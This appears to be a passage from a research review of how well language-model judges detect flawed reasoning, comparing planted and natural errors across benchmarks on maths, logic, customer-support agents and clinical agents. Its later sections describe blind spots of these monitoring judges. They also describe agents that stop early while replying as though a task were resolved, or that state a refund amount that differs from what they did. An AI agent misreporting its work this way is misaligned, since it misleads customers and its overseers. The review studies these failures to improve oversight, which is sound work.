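The results for circular arguments suggest that a right answer does not hide every flaw in the reasoning. Circular arguments contain the least real reasoning of the four, and the three open judges caught at least 88% of them. For missing premises, the probe did little better than the judges, so the models may really have failed to notice that the question lacked a fact.

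### Right answers with deliberately wrong explanations

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models judge their own flawed reasoning. In one test, they instructed a model to write a correct answer with a wrong explanation. They then showed the same model the question and its response, without mentioning the instruction, and asked whether the answer was correct but the reasoning incorrect or misleading.

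| What the model wrote | Models that recognised it, average | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, wrong reasoning | 79% | 47% | 100% |
| Wrong answer, wrong reasoning | 90% | 79% | 95% |

On average, the models recognised wrong reasoning less often when the answer was right, as answer confirmation bias would predict. GPT-5 had the largest difference in the table, while GPT-4o had a small one in the opposite direction. When the models had written a right answer with incomplete reasoning, they recognised the flaw only 46% of the time. Missing steps were again the hardest flaw to catch, this time on questions about medicine and finance as well as general knowledge.

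The test has no clean control, however. The expected reply was always "yes", so a model that said yes to everything would have scored 100%, and GPT-4o's result may partly reflect a tendency to agree. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they cannot fully separate this tendency from consistency. Nobody independently checked that each explanation was wrong, so GPT-5 may have failed to write bad reasoning rather than failed to recognise it. Wrong explanations are probably harder to invent for right answers than for wrong ones, which could account for some of the difference between 79% and 90%.

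The "dilemma" in the title concerns models' overall consistency across twelve such tests. More consistent models repeated more of the medical mistakes in a clinician-validated set. This association appeared across models but not across topics within one model, so the evidence for it comes from at most ten models. Still, it is a reason not to treat a model's agreement with its own earlier work as evidence that the work is correct.

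### Checks that do not involve solving the problem

Answer confirmation bias can explain a judge's mistake only if the judge knows the right answer. Bertolazzi and colleagues found a simpler weakness in four small models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, that classified short sums such as 5 + 8 = 16 as valid or invalid. To compare the numbers in the solution with one another, the models relied heavily on attention heads, components that carry information between positions in a text. They made this comparison in their middle layers but mostly calculated the sum in higher ones, so they checked the result before they had fully worked it out. When the researchers fed activations from higher layers back into lower ones, the models detected many more errors.

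A judge that only compared numbers would have little reason to reject a VAIR solution, since the numbers in such a solution usually agree with one another. It would also accept a wrong answer more readily if the same wrong value appeared throughout the chain, as two of the judges in the audit did. But the small models gave their verdicts without writing anything first. A judge that writes out its check can calculate the result in the text. GPT-6 Astra did this for the matchbox vehicles, so a habit of only comparing numbers cannot explain its mistake on that problem.

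Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicGraph*, compared automated verdicts on logical proofs with those of human experts. When DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp acted as the judge, it agreed with the experts on 71.5% of whole proofs, even with a reference solution. Agreement rose to 95.2%, without any reference, when the same model only translated each step into formal logic and the theorem prover Prover9 checked whether the step followed from its cited premises.

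The model evidently understood the steps well enough to translate them, but it was weak at deciding whether they followed. A prover does not fill in missing premises, and a true conclusion does not affect its verdict, so the improvement is what we would expect if LLM judges fill in premises and are more lenient when the conclusion is true. It doesn't prove that they do, because a prover is also better at logic.

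### Is training on final answers to blame?

Sun and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from reinforcement learning that rewards right answers. Such training encourages a model to find an answer and confirm it, but not to check the steps of someone else's argument. Tu and colleagues note that reasoning models usually receive no direct supervision on the quality of their reasoning, but they use this to explain why solvers reach right answers through flawed steps, not why judges accept those steps.

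Sun and colleagues say they did not test this idea. The results for the nine judges do not show whether it is correct either, because companies rarely disclose enough about how they train their models to explain why the detection rates differed so much. Sun and colleagues speculate that some developers have already found ways to improve how models evaluate reasoning, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 were especially good at detecting missing premises and shuffled steps.

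A direct test would have one model judge the same flawed solutions before and after it is trained with rewards for right answers. If the training causes the bias, the model should accept more bad reasoning after training when the answer is right. The test should include only problems the model can solve both before and after training, because an improved ability to solve them could also change its judgments.

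## Which kinds of planted error do judges catch, and can they locate them?

In short solutions, judges catch most steps that contradict the text around them but often fail to notice a missing step. They are much better at rejecting a faulty chain than at identifying which step is wrong. The fullest evidence comes from C2-Faith, for which Mittal and Arike damaged 450 solutions that people had already checked step by step.

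### One illogical step

The solutions have between 8 and 30 steps, with a median of 13. A language model rewrote one step in each solution, and its instructions suggested reversing a comparison, swapping quantities, adding an unjustified assumption or applying the wrong rule.

One such edit turns 5! = 120 into 4! = 24. The new equation is true, so a judge cannot catch the error by checking the arithmetic. It has to notice that the solution needed 5! at that point.

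The judges had to decide whether a given step followed and, in a separate task, find the first step in a whole chain that did not follow, if there was one. The table gives the results for whole chains.

| Measure | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| False-alarm rate | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |
| Net discrimination | 34.4 points | 39.1 points | 53.8 points |
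| Names the right step | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |

Subtracting false alarms changes the order of the judges here too. GPT-4.1 has a slightly higher detection rate than DeepSeek-V3.1 but the lowest net discrimination. o4-mini has the highest net discrimination, as it did when the step was pointed out.

A judge that reads 13 steps has 13 chances to raise an unfounded objection, so the false-alarm rates on whole chains are less alarming than they look. If o4-mini had flagged each sound step independently at 10.4%, its rate when the step was pointed out, it would have flagged about 76% of the flawless 13-step chains. DeepSeek-V3.1, at 29.6%, would have flagged nearly all of them. Both flagged fewer than that, so they must have been less strict with each step when they read the whole chain.

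Some of the false alarms may have been reasonable. The prompts for these two tasks, as printed in the appendix, have a place for the steps but not for the problem. A judge of the pencil solution would then see 4 × 12 = 48 without knowing about the boxes. The first task's instructions also require each step to follow from the preceding steps alone, so a strict judge would have to reject any step that takes a new fact from the problem. Mittal and Arike did not test whether adding the problem to the prompts would lower the false-alarm rate.

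### Naming the wrong step

o4-mini named the right step in 68% of corrupted chains, a different step in 26% and no step in 6%. The other two judges named a different step in about 32%. Of all the steps named, 76% to 81% were within two steps of the planted error, so Mittal and Arike conclude that judges often find the right region even when they miss the exact step.

The figures support this only in part. When o4-mini named a step, it was exactly right 72% of the time, within one step 76% and within two steps 79%, so it had few near misses. The study's average distances imply that a wrongly named step was about five steps from the planted error for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and about four for DeepSeek-V3.1. In a chain of 13 steps, a judge that is five steps off has probably flagged something other than the planted error.

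The judges also tended to name a step that came too early. The average error was −1.20 steps for o4-mini, −0.82 for GPT-4.1 and −0.44 for DeepSeek-V3.1, counting correct choices as zero. Mittal and Arike suspect that judges stop at the first step that looks suspicious. The judges were prompted to name the first faulty step, which encourages this. A judge that wrongly objected to step 2 would have to name it even if it had also found the planted error in step 8. The localisation scores may therefore understate how many planted errors the judges noticed.

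Net discrimination can also understate how often a judge finds the planted error. GPT-4.1 scored only 34.4 points but named the right step in 57.6% of the chains with planted errors. A random choice among 13 steps would be right about 8% of the time. GPT-4.1's localisation rate can exceed its net discrimination because it would have rejected many of these chains even without the planted error. Noticing the error in such a chain improves localisation but does not change the verdict.

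Judges in C2-Faith wrote short explanations, but the localisation score depends only on the step number, so a judge can get credit for naming the right step for the wrong reason. *Tampered ML* (2026), a test of how models judge machine-learning research, is stricter. It counts a critique as finding the planted flaw only if the critique identifies what was changed, how it was changed and why the change is a flaw.

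### Errors in symbols and errors in words

Mittal and Arike sorted the rewritten steps by how closely they resembled the originals. The table shows how often o4-mini caught each kind when the step was pointed out.

| Edit | Number of chains | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Number changed, rest almost identical | 130 | 93.1% |
| Operator changed, rest almost identical | 117 | 94.9% |
| Minor rewrite | 161 | 91.3% |
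| Moderate rewrite | 37 | 81.1% |
| Major rewrite | 5 | 100.0% |

Moderate rewrites seem to be the hardest to catch, perhaps because they change too much for judges to simply compare them with the earlier steps but still sound plausible. The evidence is thin, since o4-mini caught 30 of the 37 moderate rewrites, and catching four more would have put them level with the minor rewrites.

Another comparison gives a similar result, though it includes only 36 missed errors. The steps that o4-mini caught had a higher average density of mathematical symbols than the ones it missed (0.235 against 0.139). Missed steps more often contained procedural words such as "let", "cancel" and "substitute". A judge can check an equation by recalculating it, but to check a sentence about cancelling a factor it has to determine whether the cancellation is allowed.

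GPT-4.1 and o4-mini also caught more errors near the end of the chain than near the beginning. In this task the judge was shown the rewritten step and only the text before it, so it had more text to compare the step with when the error came later.

The three judges unanimously caught 79.8% of the errors, and very few errors escaped all of them. Mittal and Arike suggest that combining the judges could raise the detection rate above 98%. But if one objection is enough to reject a step, the combined false-alarm rate would be at least 29.6%, which is DeepSeek-V3.1's own rate, and could reach 51.4% if the judges never flagged the same sound step.

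### Missing steps

In a separate test, Mittal and Arike deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the middle steps in each chain. For example, a 13-step chain has 8 middle steps, so it lost 1, 3, 4 or 6 of them. The judges saw the problem and the shortened chain, and scored how much of the necessary reasoning was present on a scale from 0 to 4. A score of 4 meant all of it, 3 meant most of it, and 2 meant several important steps were missing. GPT-4.1 also produced reference scores, using the original chain and a list of the deleted steps.

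| Middle steps deleted | Reference | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 |
| 30% | 3.06 | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 |
| 70% | 2.17 | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

The judges noticed the gaps to some extent, since their average marks fell with every increase in deletions. Between the lightest and heaviest levels of deletion, the marks from GPT-4.1 and o4-mini fell about two thirds as much as the reference marks, and those from DeepSeek-V3.1 fell about half as much. The judges were much worse at telling which of two equally shortened chains had lost more of its reasoning. Their rank correlation with the reference marks never exceeded 0.331. For DeepSeek-V3.1 it was practically zero at the lightest level, where it gave 95.1% of the chains full marks.

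It is harder to say whether the marks are too generous. The reference came from a model that had exact information about what was missing, and nobody checked it against human marks. Even the heaviest deletion leaves 7 of 13 steps in a typical chain, which a judge could fairly call "most". The judges also never marked an intact chain, so the test cannot show how much a single deletion lowered their marks.

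In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) asked judges whether the answers in solutions to GSM8K problems followed from the reasoning, instead of asking for a mark. In one version, Madiraju deleted a required calculation, and in another, added an invented fact that seemed to support the solution. The table shows the percentage of solutions that each judge called invalid.

| Judge | Intact | Step deleted | Fact invented |
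|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 3.3 | 22.0 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 2.0 | 4.7 | 29.3 |

The judges passed between 78% and 99% of the solutions with a deleted step. Qwen2.5-3B approved almost everything, so its results are weak evidence about omissions in particular. Gemma-4-26B's results are more informative because it rejected solutions with invented facts six times as often as solutions with deleted steps. Its net discrimination was 27.3 points for invented facts and only 2.7 for deleted steps.

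Madiraju points out that passing these solutions is defensible, because the judges had to decide whether the answer followed, not whether every step was written out. If the pencil solution said only that there were 4 boxes of 12 and that 48 − 18 = 30, most readers would fill in 4 × 12 = 48 themselves.

In another of Madiraju's experiments, Gemma-4-E2B had to reach the answer from a chain with one intermediate value deleted. It succeeded 41.6% of the time when the gap was early in the chain, 77.5% when it was in the middle and 97.9% when it was late. When the value was wrong instead of missing, the success rates were 18.6%, 22.5% and 34.5%. The model did much better with a missing value than with a wrong one, so a judge that checks whether the solution can be completed has some reason to treat gaps more leniently.

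That leniency is a mistake when the task requires every inference to be explicit. In one logic puzzle from Wu and colleagues, a solver combined two facts to reach a conclusion but left out the rule that connected them. The LLM judges accepted the step, but the formal verifier rejected it. Sun and colleagues also found missing steps especially hard for judges, even though the marking scheme penalized logical leaps.

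*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* offers an explanation from work on clinical notes. A judge that looks for evidence of an error can quote a wrong dose, but an omission leaves nothing to quote. The study draws on AbsenceBench (Fu and colleagues, 2025), which traced the problem to the way language models attend to parts of their input, since a gap is not a part they can attend to. Models did much better when the researchers marked each place where something was missing. A judge cannot use that remedy, because adding the markers requires already knowing where the omissions are.

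In the same study, a panel checked suspected errors in clinical notes. It upheld 32.2% of the suspected wrong doses and 24.6% of the suspected fabrications, but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. This fits the explanation, though many of the suspected omissions may have been unfounded.

### Filler in place of a step

A planted error can also remove reasoning without leaving a visible gap. The *FluffInjector* benchmark replaces 25% to 40% of a chain's steps with empty commentary, such as a reminder to slow down and check the minus signs, but keeps the number of steps and the final answer the same. In the pencil solution, the line 4 × 12 = 48 might become "Let's make sure we have read the question carefully."

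GPT-4.1 accepted 37.43% of these chains, catching about 63%. The judges in Madiraju's study did much worse with deleted steps, but the comparison is loose because GPT-4.1 is a far more capable model and each of its chains was missing several steps instead of one. Filler may also be easier to catch because it gives the judge a sentence to object to.

The researchers then trained a model, SmartRM, to check whether each step continues the reasoning. It accepted only 2.68% of the chains with filler and classified 97.27% of all chains correctly. Since every chain with filler has a good counterpart, SmartRM must have rejected only about 3% of the good ones. This shows that a model can learn to detect this kind of filler. But SmartRM may have learned to recognise phrases typical of filler, in which case it would do less well on a step that contains equations but proves nothing.

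Other models trained to score reasoning react to missing steps in different ways. *From Proof to Program* (2025) removed steps at random from solutions that a process reward model had approved. The model still approved 89% of the solutions with 5% of the steps removed, and 81% with 20% removed. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* reports that scores changed substantially when chains were cut short or incomplete. Both can be true, because a score can fall a long way without crossing the threshold for rejection.

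### Do better instructions help?

Telling a judge what counts as an error can help a great deal, but telling it to look for omissions can make it less useful. Park and colleagues compared three prompts for judging chains of moral reasoning about images. Some chains contained an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail. The generic prompt asked only whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The second prompt defined the three types of error and asked which, if any, was present. The third also told the judge to check whether a necessary premise was missing. The figures below are percentages, except for net discrimination, which is in points.

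| Prompt | False alarms | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Invented details caught | Net discrimination, omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 20 | 31 | 75 | 82 | 11 |
| With definitions | 20 | 79 | 98 | 99 | 59 |
| Aimed at omissions | 50 | 90 | 82 | 80 | 40 |

The definitions raised the detection rate for omissions by 48 points without increasing false alarms. The prompt aimed at omissions added another 11 points, but the false-alarm rate rose from 20% to 50%, so net discrimination for omissions fell from 59 to 40 points. With this prompt, judges apparently reported omissions too readily, and they also caught fewer contradictions and invented details.

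The gain from the definitions is probably smaller than it looks. When Park and colleagues built the test, they had a judge with the same list of error types check each planted error, and they edited the chain again if the judge could not confirm that the error was present. This removed many of the omissions that such a judge would miss.

People also struggled with omissions. When Park and colleagues asked 800 people the generic question, participants caught 39.4% of the omissions, 69.0% of the contradictions and 66.3% of the invented details. They also flagged 15.5% of the clean chains. Some may have thought the missing premise was too obvious to mention.

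For clinical notes, the automated prompt search in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found a different approach, in which the judge lists what the note should contain and checks for each item instead of searching for gaps. This may be harder to apply to reasoning chains, because the judge has to solve the problem before it can list the steps a solution needs. It could then be inclined to accept any solution that reaches the same answer.

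Telling a model to be careful can also make it less accurate. Madiraju told Gemma-4-E2B to label each question as one to answer, query or reject before responding. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%. This is only weak evidence about judges, because it comes from one prompt and one small model that was answering questions rather than judging solutions. Mittal and Arike used only one prompt for each task and acknowledge that better wording might remove some of the failures they found.

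### Why did other judges miss a changed number?

When the step was pointed out, o4-mini caught 93% of the C2-Faith errors in which little more than a number had changed. Yet the three judges in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* accepted solutions with a wrong number about as often as clean ones. Both tests left the later steps unchanged, so the wrong number conflicted with what followed, but the tests differ in almost every other way.

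| | C2-Faith, whole chains | Audit of CoT-Pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Median of 13 short steps | Medians of 3,700 to 24,000 tokens |
| Planted error | A language model rewrote one step to break the logic | A program changed one number slightly |
| Judge's task | Name the first step that does not follow | List any errors, then accept or reject the solution |
| Clean controls flagged | 40–55% | 2–10% |
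| Corrupted chains flagged | 88–94% | 2–8% |
| Judges | GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1, o4-mini | DeepSeek V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, R1-distill |

False alarms, which both studies measured, account for a large part of the difference in detection rates. Those rates are more than 80 points apart, but net discrimination differs by only about 35 to 55 points. That gap is still too large to ignore, and the C2-Faith judges named the right step far too often to have been guessing. The audit's judges may also have noticed some of the wrong numbers but not flagged them because they seemed minor.

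Changed numbers do not seem inherently hard to detect, since o4-mini caught these edits about as often as the others. In the audit, the way the number changed also made little difference, and the edit's position within the middle of the chain changed the pass rate by at most 3 points.

Whether anything depended on the number could matter more, though this explanation is untested. Mittal and Arike altered steps that people had marked as advancing the solution, whereas some of the audit's edits may have been harmless.

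**Length.** A rewritten step in C2-Faith has about 12 words, so a typical chain has around 150. The shortest solutions in the audit, from the Portuguese exams, are typically at least ten times as long. Judges in the audit therefore have far more text to search, which makes a stray number easier to overlook.

Within each study, chain length made little difference to detection. The chains in which o4-mini missed the error averaged 14.8 steps, against 14.4 for those in which it caught it. In the audit, the judges missed the wrong number in the short exam solutions as well as in the long competition ones. But the two studies' ranges of length barely overlap, if at all, so neither study would show a sharp fall in detection somewhere between 150 words and several thousand tokens.

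C2-Faith instructed judges to examine the links between steps, while the audit instructed them to assess the solution as a whole. Park and colleagues found that the wording of a prompt can change detection rates considerably, although it affected the detection of contradictions less than that of omissions. No one has tried both prompts on the same mathematical solutions.

The audit's judges also saw the problem, so answer confirmation bias could have influenced them. If the C2-Faith judges did not see the problem, they had no reliable way to find the right answer themselves. They also did not see the solution's final answer when the step was pointed out to them. This explanation fits both results, but it is a guess until someone adds the problem to the C2-Faith prompts and measures the change.

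No model was used as a judge in both studies. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 came out about a year after GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, so it seems unlikely that they failed because they were generally weaker, but they could still be worse at this particular task. Giving V4-Flash the 450 C2-Faith chains with the audit's prompt would help narrow down the cause. If it caught most of the errors, the length of the solutions or the type of edit would most likely explain its failure in the audit. If it missed them, the prompt or the judge itself would be the more likely cause.

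## Do results with planted errors predict how judges handle real ones?

Planted errors seem to show which kinds of mistake judges tend to miss, but they are a poor guide to how often judges miss the mistakes that solvers make on their own. The evidence is indirect, because no published study seems to have given the same judges both planted and natural errors in reasoning chains and compared the judges' rankings on the two. The closest comparison is very small and uses records of an AI agent's actions.

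Later steps usually build on a natural error. In the pencil problem, a solver that works out 4 × 12 as 46 will probably go on to answer 28. A planted error often leaves the later steps unchanged, so they contradict it. A judge that compares neighbouring lines should therefore do better on planted errors, while a judge that solves the problem itself should do better on natural ones, because they are more likely to change the final answer.

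Planted errors can also be easier to spot if the model that rewrites a step has a different style from the solver. They can be harmless if no later step uses the changed number. So there is no general reason to expect planted errors to be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

### How benchmarks of natural errors work

Before judges can be tested on natural errors, people have to find those errors. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 solutions that twelve open models had written for school, competition and olympiad problems. Three people with doctoral-level training in mathematics looked for the earliest error in each solution, using a reference solution. If they disagreed, up to two more people joined, and Zheng and colleagues kept the solution only if three people gave the same label. They discarded about 30% of the solutions along the way, probably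 including many with the errors that are hardest to judge.

The annotators marked only the earliest error because it is debatable whether later steps count as errors. In the natural version of the pencil solution, for example, the step 46 − 18 = 28 is correct arithmetic but uses a wrong number.

A judge has to name the first wrong step or declare the whole solution correct. Its score, called F1, combines its accuracy a on faulty solutions with its accuracy b on sound ones:

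F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A judge that flags every solution has b = 0 and scores 0, and a judge that flags none also scores 0. The table gives some of the first results as percentages. The two columns before the average are the olympiad-level sets.

| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.9 | 5.1 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
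| QwQ-32B-Preview | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

These models date from 2024, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the labels are more useful now. The annotators found errors in 3.5% of right-answer solutions to GSM8K problems, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. Right answers with flawed reasoning are therefore common on hard problems, at least for solvers of that generation. This makes it more plausible that the judges in the audit of CoT-Pass@k had good reason to reject 38% of the older solvers' right-answer solutions.

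Even so, 1,700 of the 2,221 faulty solutions in ProcessBench end in a wrong answer, and the other 521 end in a right one. A judge that only compared final answers would reject 77% of the faulty solutions and none of the 1,179 sound ones. ProcessBench partly avoids rewarding such a judge by requiring it to identify the faulty step, but the 521 solutions with right answers are a better test of whether a judge checks the reasoning.

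*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeltaBench, a benchmark of 1,236 longer solutions in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. Early reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions, which average 4,418 tokens. GPT-4 divided each solution into sections, and people with postgraduate degrees marked every section that contained an error. A judge has to list all the faulty sections. Its F1 score combines the share of its flags that are right with the share of faulty sections it finds. If four sections are faulty and a judge flags three sections, two of them correctly, those shares are 67% and 50%, and its F1 is 57%. The best judge in early 2025, GPT-4 Turbo, averaged 40.8%.

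The two benchmarks produce different rankings of judges. On ProcessBench, o1-mini scored far higher than GPT-4o, but He and colleagues found no advantage for o1-mini or o1-preview over ordinary models, and o1-preview scored below GPT-4o mini. Their judges had to find every faulty section in a long solution, whereas the ProcessBench task is to find the first faulty step in a short one. Since rankings can differ between two sets of natural errors, a test with planted errors cannot be expected to predict both.

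*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024) introduced a third benchmark, REVEAL, which tests whether a judge can tell if a chain correctly justifies its final answer.

### How closely do planted errors resemble natural ones?

DeltaBench gives some idea of how closely the usual planted errors match real ones. In its mathematical solutions, 25.3% of the errors were reasoning errors, 15.7% were misunderstandings and 15.4% were miscalculations. A test that only changes numbers therefore resembles only a small share of real errors. The mix also depends on the solver, since miscalculations made up 17.9% of the errors by QwQ-32B-Preview and 3.1% of those by DeepSeek-R1.

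The annotators also judged 27% of the sections redundant, so an error planted in a random section would have about a one-in-four chance of landing in reasoning that does not help reach the answer. This supports the objection that some of the wrong numbers in the audit of CoT-Pass@k were harmless, but a quarter of the errors being harmless is far too few to explain the judges' results.

The three C2-Faith judges score 63.5% (o4-mini), 53.1% (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 50.6% (GPT-4.1) by the ProcessBench formula. C2-Faith and part of ProcessBench both use problems from MATH, and on the natural errors in that part of ProcessBench, the older o1-mini scored 88.9% and GPT-4o 63.6%. Planted errors look harder by this measure, but the difference may have little to do with whether the errors were planted. The C2-Faith chains have about twice as many steps, and the judges apparently did not see the problem,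 which may have caused many of their false alarms.

Planted errors can closely resemble natural ones and still be a poor substitute for them. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes a program that planted mistakes in multiplications. For each of three models, the researchers took 100 solutions with a miscalculation and used the program to generate 10,000 candidate errors for the step that had gone wrong. The candidates included the model's own error in 95% to 99% of cases. Yet training on planted errors did not teach the models to correct their own mistakes. Matching the content of natural errors may therefore not be enough, although the study tested solvers and does not show that tests of judges fail in the same way.

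In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), a study of how models reason about software vulnerabilities, the researchers first checked that their types of error occur in real model reasoning. They then planted errors of those types to measure how well a judge detects them, and finally ran the judge on natural reasoning. They planted errors because nobody had labelled the natural ones, so it remained unknown what share of natural errors the judge catches.

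### Do judges keep their order?

A test with planted errors could still help us choose a judge if the best judge on planted errors were also the best on natural ones. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) made a related comparison with more recent models in *RealMath-Eval*. They collected 224 handwritten exam solutions by high-school students and had various language models write another 224 in the role of a student. Experts marked both sets, and four judges then marked them using a reference solution and a marking scheme.

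| Judge | Mark exactly right, models | Mark exactly right, students | Off by two or more, models | Off by two or more, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.6% | 37.7% | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 57.8% | 37.9% | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.6% | 33.9% | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.4% | 25.9% | 43.4% | 48.7% |

All four judges did worse on the students' work, but their ranking stayed the same except that the top two swapped places, and the gap between those two on the students' solutions was too small to matter. A second person re-marked 50 of the students' solutions, gave the same mark 82% of the time and was never off by two or more, so the task was not especially ambiguous.

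If tests with planted errors worked like tests with the model-written solutions, they would identify the better judges but overstate how good those judges are. This assumption is very uncertain because neither set of solutions contains planted errors. Also, the judges that developers use in training read solutions written by models, so students' errors are not necessarily the ones that results with planted errors should predict.

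The study does raise the worry that a language model asked to plant hundreds of errors might keep repeating a few kinds. When Mao and colleagues compared numerical representations of the errors, the models' errors formed tight clusters, while the students' errors were much more varied.

Natural errors can also carry through to later steps, so a judge must decide how much credit to give work that follows from a mistake. In 64 cases, Gemini 3 Pro's mark for a student was off by two or more. The most common reason, in 26 of them, was how it penalised an error, often because it gave partial credit for work that followed from a miscalculation. This problem doesn't arise when an experimenter changes one line and leaves the rest correct, because no later work follows from the planted error.

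The ranking of judges may also be less stable than these four suggest. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges of whether agents' work met a list of requirements. Although the three had similar overall scores, their mistakes overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. Judges whose mistakes differ this much could easily rank differently when the mix of errors changes.

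ProcessBench would make it fairly easy to compare judges directly on planted and real errors. An experimenter could plant errors in its 1,179 sound solutions, give several judges both these and the 521 flawed solutions that have right answers, and check whether the judges rank in the same order on both sets.

### Missing rules in natural proofs

Judges' weakness on missing steps carries over most clearly from planted to natural errors. The solvers in LogicGraph wrote their proofs freely, so none of the errors were planted, and the most common ones included conclusions drawn from too few premises.

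In the logic puzzle mentioned earlier, QwQ-32B's proof left out the rule that "operational" and "dispensers" together imply "controlled". The LLM judges accepted this proof, just as they accepted another solver's proof that cited the rule. Wu and colleagues believe that judges fill such gaps themselves, from the context or from what seems plausible.

This leniency is as defensible as it was for Madiraju's deleted calculations, since a reader could find the rule in the puzzle. Wu and colleagues also show only one worked case, and we can't tell from their figures how many of the judges' mistakes were of this kind.

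Judges also rejected valid steps in natural proofs. In a single step, one solver concluded that there was no infection because one of two things had to be true and either would rule it out. The theorem prover Prover9 confirmed the step, but DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, acting as the judge, called it invalid. A planted-error test would miss this weakness if its clean controls spelled out every step.

Judges do better when they reason longer. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp agreed with people on 71.5% of whole proofs in its ordinary mode and 83.6% in its thinking mode. Gemini 3 Pro agreed on 83.9%. Both models still fell well short of the formal checker.

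### Planted and natural faults in an agent's record

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as one that looks up an order. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested judges on records of a simulated customer-support agent. A program planted one mistake in a correct run, such as skipping an eligibility check before a refund, then replayed the run so that the tools' responses fitted the change. One judge saw every step and had to check each one, while the other saw only the customer's request and the final reply. Both judges were the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

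Mohammadi also ran that model as the agent in 60 episodes. Fixed rules detected a fault in 13, all of them early stops, in which the agent replied before finishing the task. The last two rows of the table come from a rerun of the same prompts.

| Records | Judge that checks the steps | Judge that sees only the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults flagged | 85.7% | 61.3% |
| Clean runs flagged | 0% | 33.0% |
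| Natural faults flagged | 6 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| Episodes without a known fault flagged | 4 of 47 | 18 of 47 |

The judge that checked the steps did much better on planted faults than the judge that saw only the reply, but it found fewer natural ones. It flagged 44 of 50 planted early stops. In the same rerun, its net discrimination on the natural episodes was 38 points, compared with 46 for the other judge.

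The planted early stops ended with a message asking the customer to wait. In the seven natural early stops that the step-checking judge missed, the agent looked up the order and then gave an answer that read as if the problem had been resolved. The program that planted the errors never produced this kind of early stop, so the two sets tested different things under the same label.

These results do not show that judges should ignore the steps. There were only thirteen faults, ten of them from one type of request, and the judge was marking its own model's work. The fixed rules also cannot detect every fault. The step-checking judge flagged four other episodes, and all four contained a repeated tool call, which may have been a real mistake. A judge given only the reply cannot detect a skipped check that leaves the reply unchanged. On planted faults of this kind, the reply-only judge's net discrimination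 was zero, while the step-checking judge caught every one.

Two details of the planted faults show how they can make test results misleading. In some faults, the agent refunded the wrong amount but stated the right one in its reply, a contradiction that never appeared when the model ran the agent itself. In another type, the program added one of four invented promises to the reply. The step-checking judge caught one of these promises all eight times it appeared, but caught the other three only once in 42 appearances combined. Its 18% detection rate on that type therefore depended almost entirely on how often the program chose the promise that the judge always caught.

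### Clinical actions

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, used the same method on agents that work with patients' electronic health records. She planted 416 faults of eight types in correct runs and gave the altered runs to six open-weight judges. She also ran a rule-based checker that compares each action with the patient's record. The table gives detection rates for the checker and for the judges' majority verdict when they saw the full run.

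| Planted fault | Majority of judges | Rule-based checker |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | 100% | 30% |
| Wrong medical code | 100% | 0% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 95% | 100% |
| Misreported clinical value | 35% | 70% |
| All eight types | 87% | 71% |

Together, the judges and the checker caught 97% of the faults, because each found types that the other missed. But the overall rates depend on how common each type of fault is. If most real faults were misreported values, the majority verdict would catch far fewer than 87%. The checker also could not raise a false alarm on the clean runs, because Ghafouri had used it to select them.

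Ghafouri then applied the checker to natural runs. It flagged 9 (1.5%) of the 587 that the benchmark's own scoring had accepted. In all nine, the agent correctly placed no order but had not looked up the laboratory result that would justify the decision. In the planted skipped checks, the agent placed an order. Ghafouri does not report the judges' verdicts on the nine natural runs, so it is unclear whether the 95% detection rate for planted skipped checks applies to them.

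Natural faults are also much rarer than planted ones, so false alarms make up a larger share of a judge's warnings. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs were faulty, only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct.

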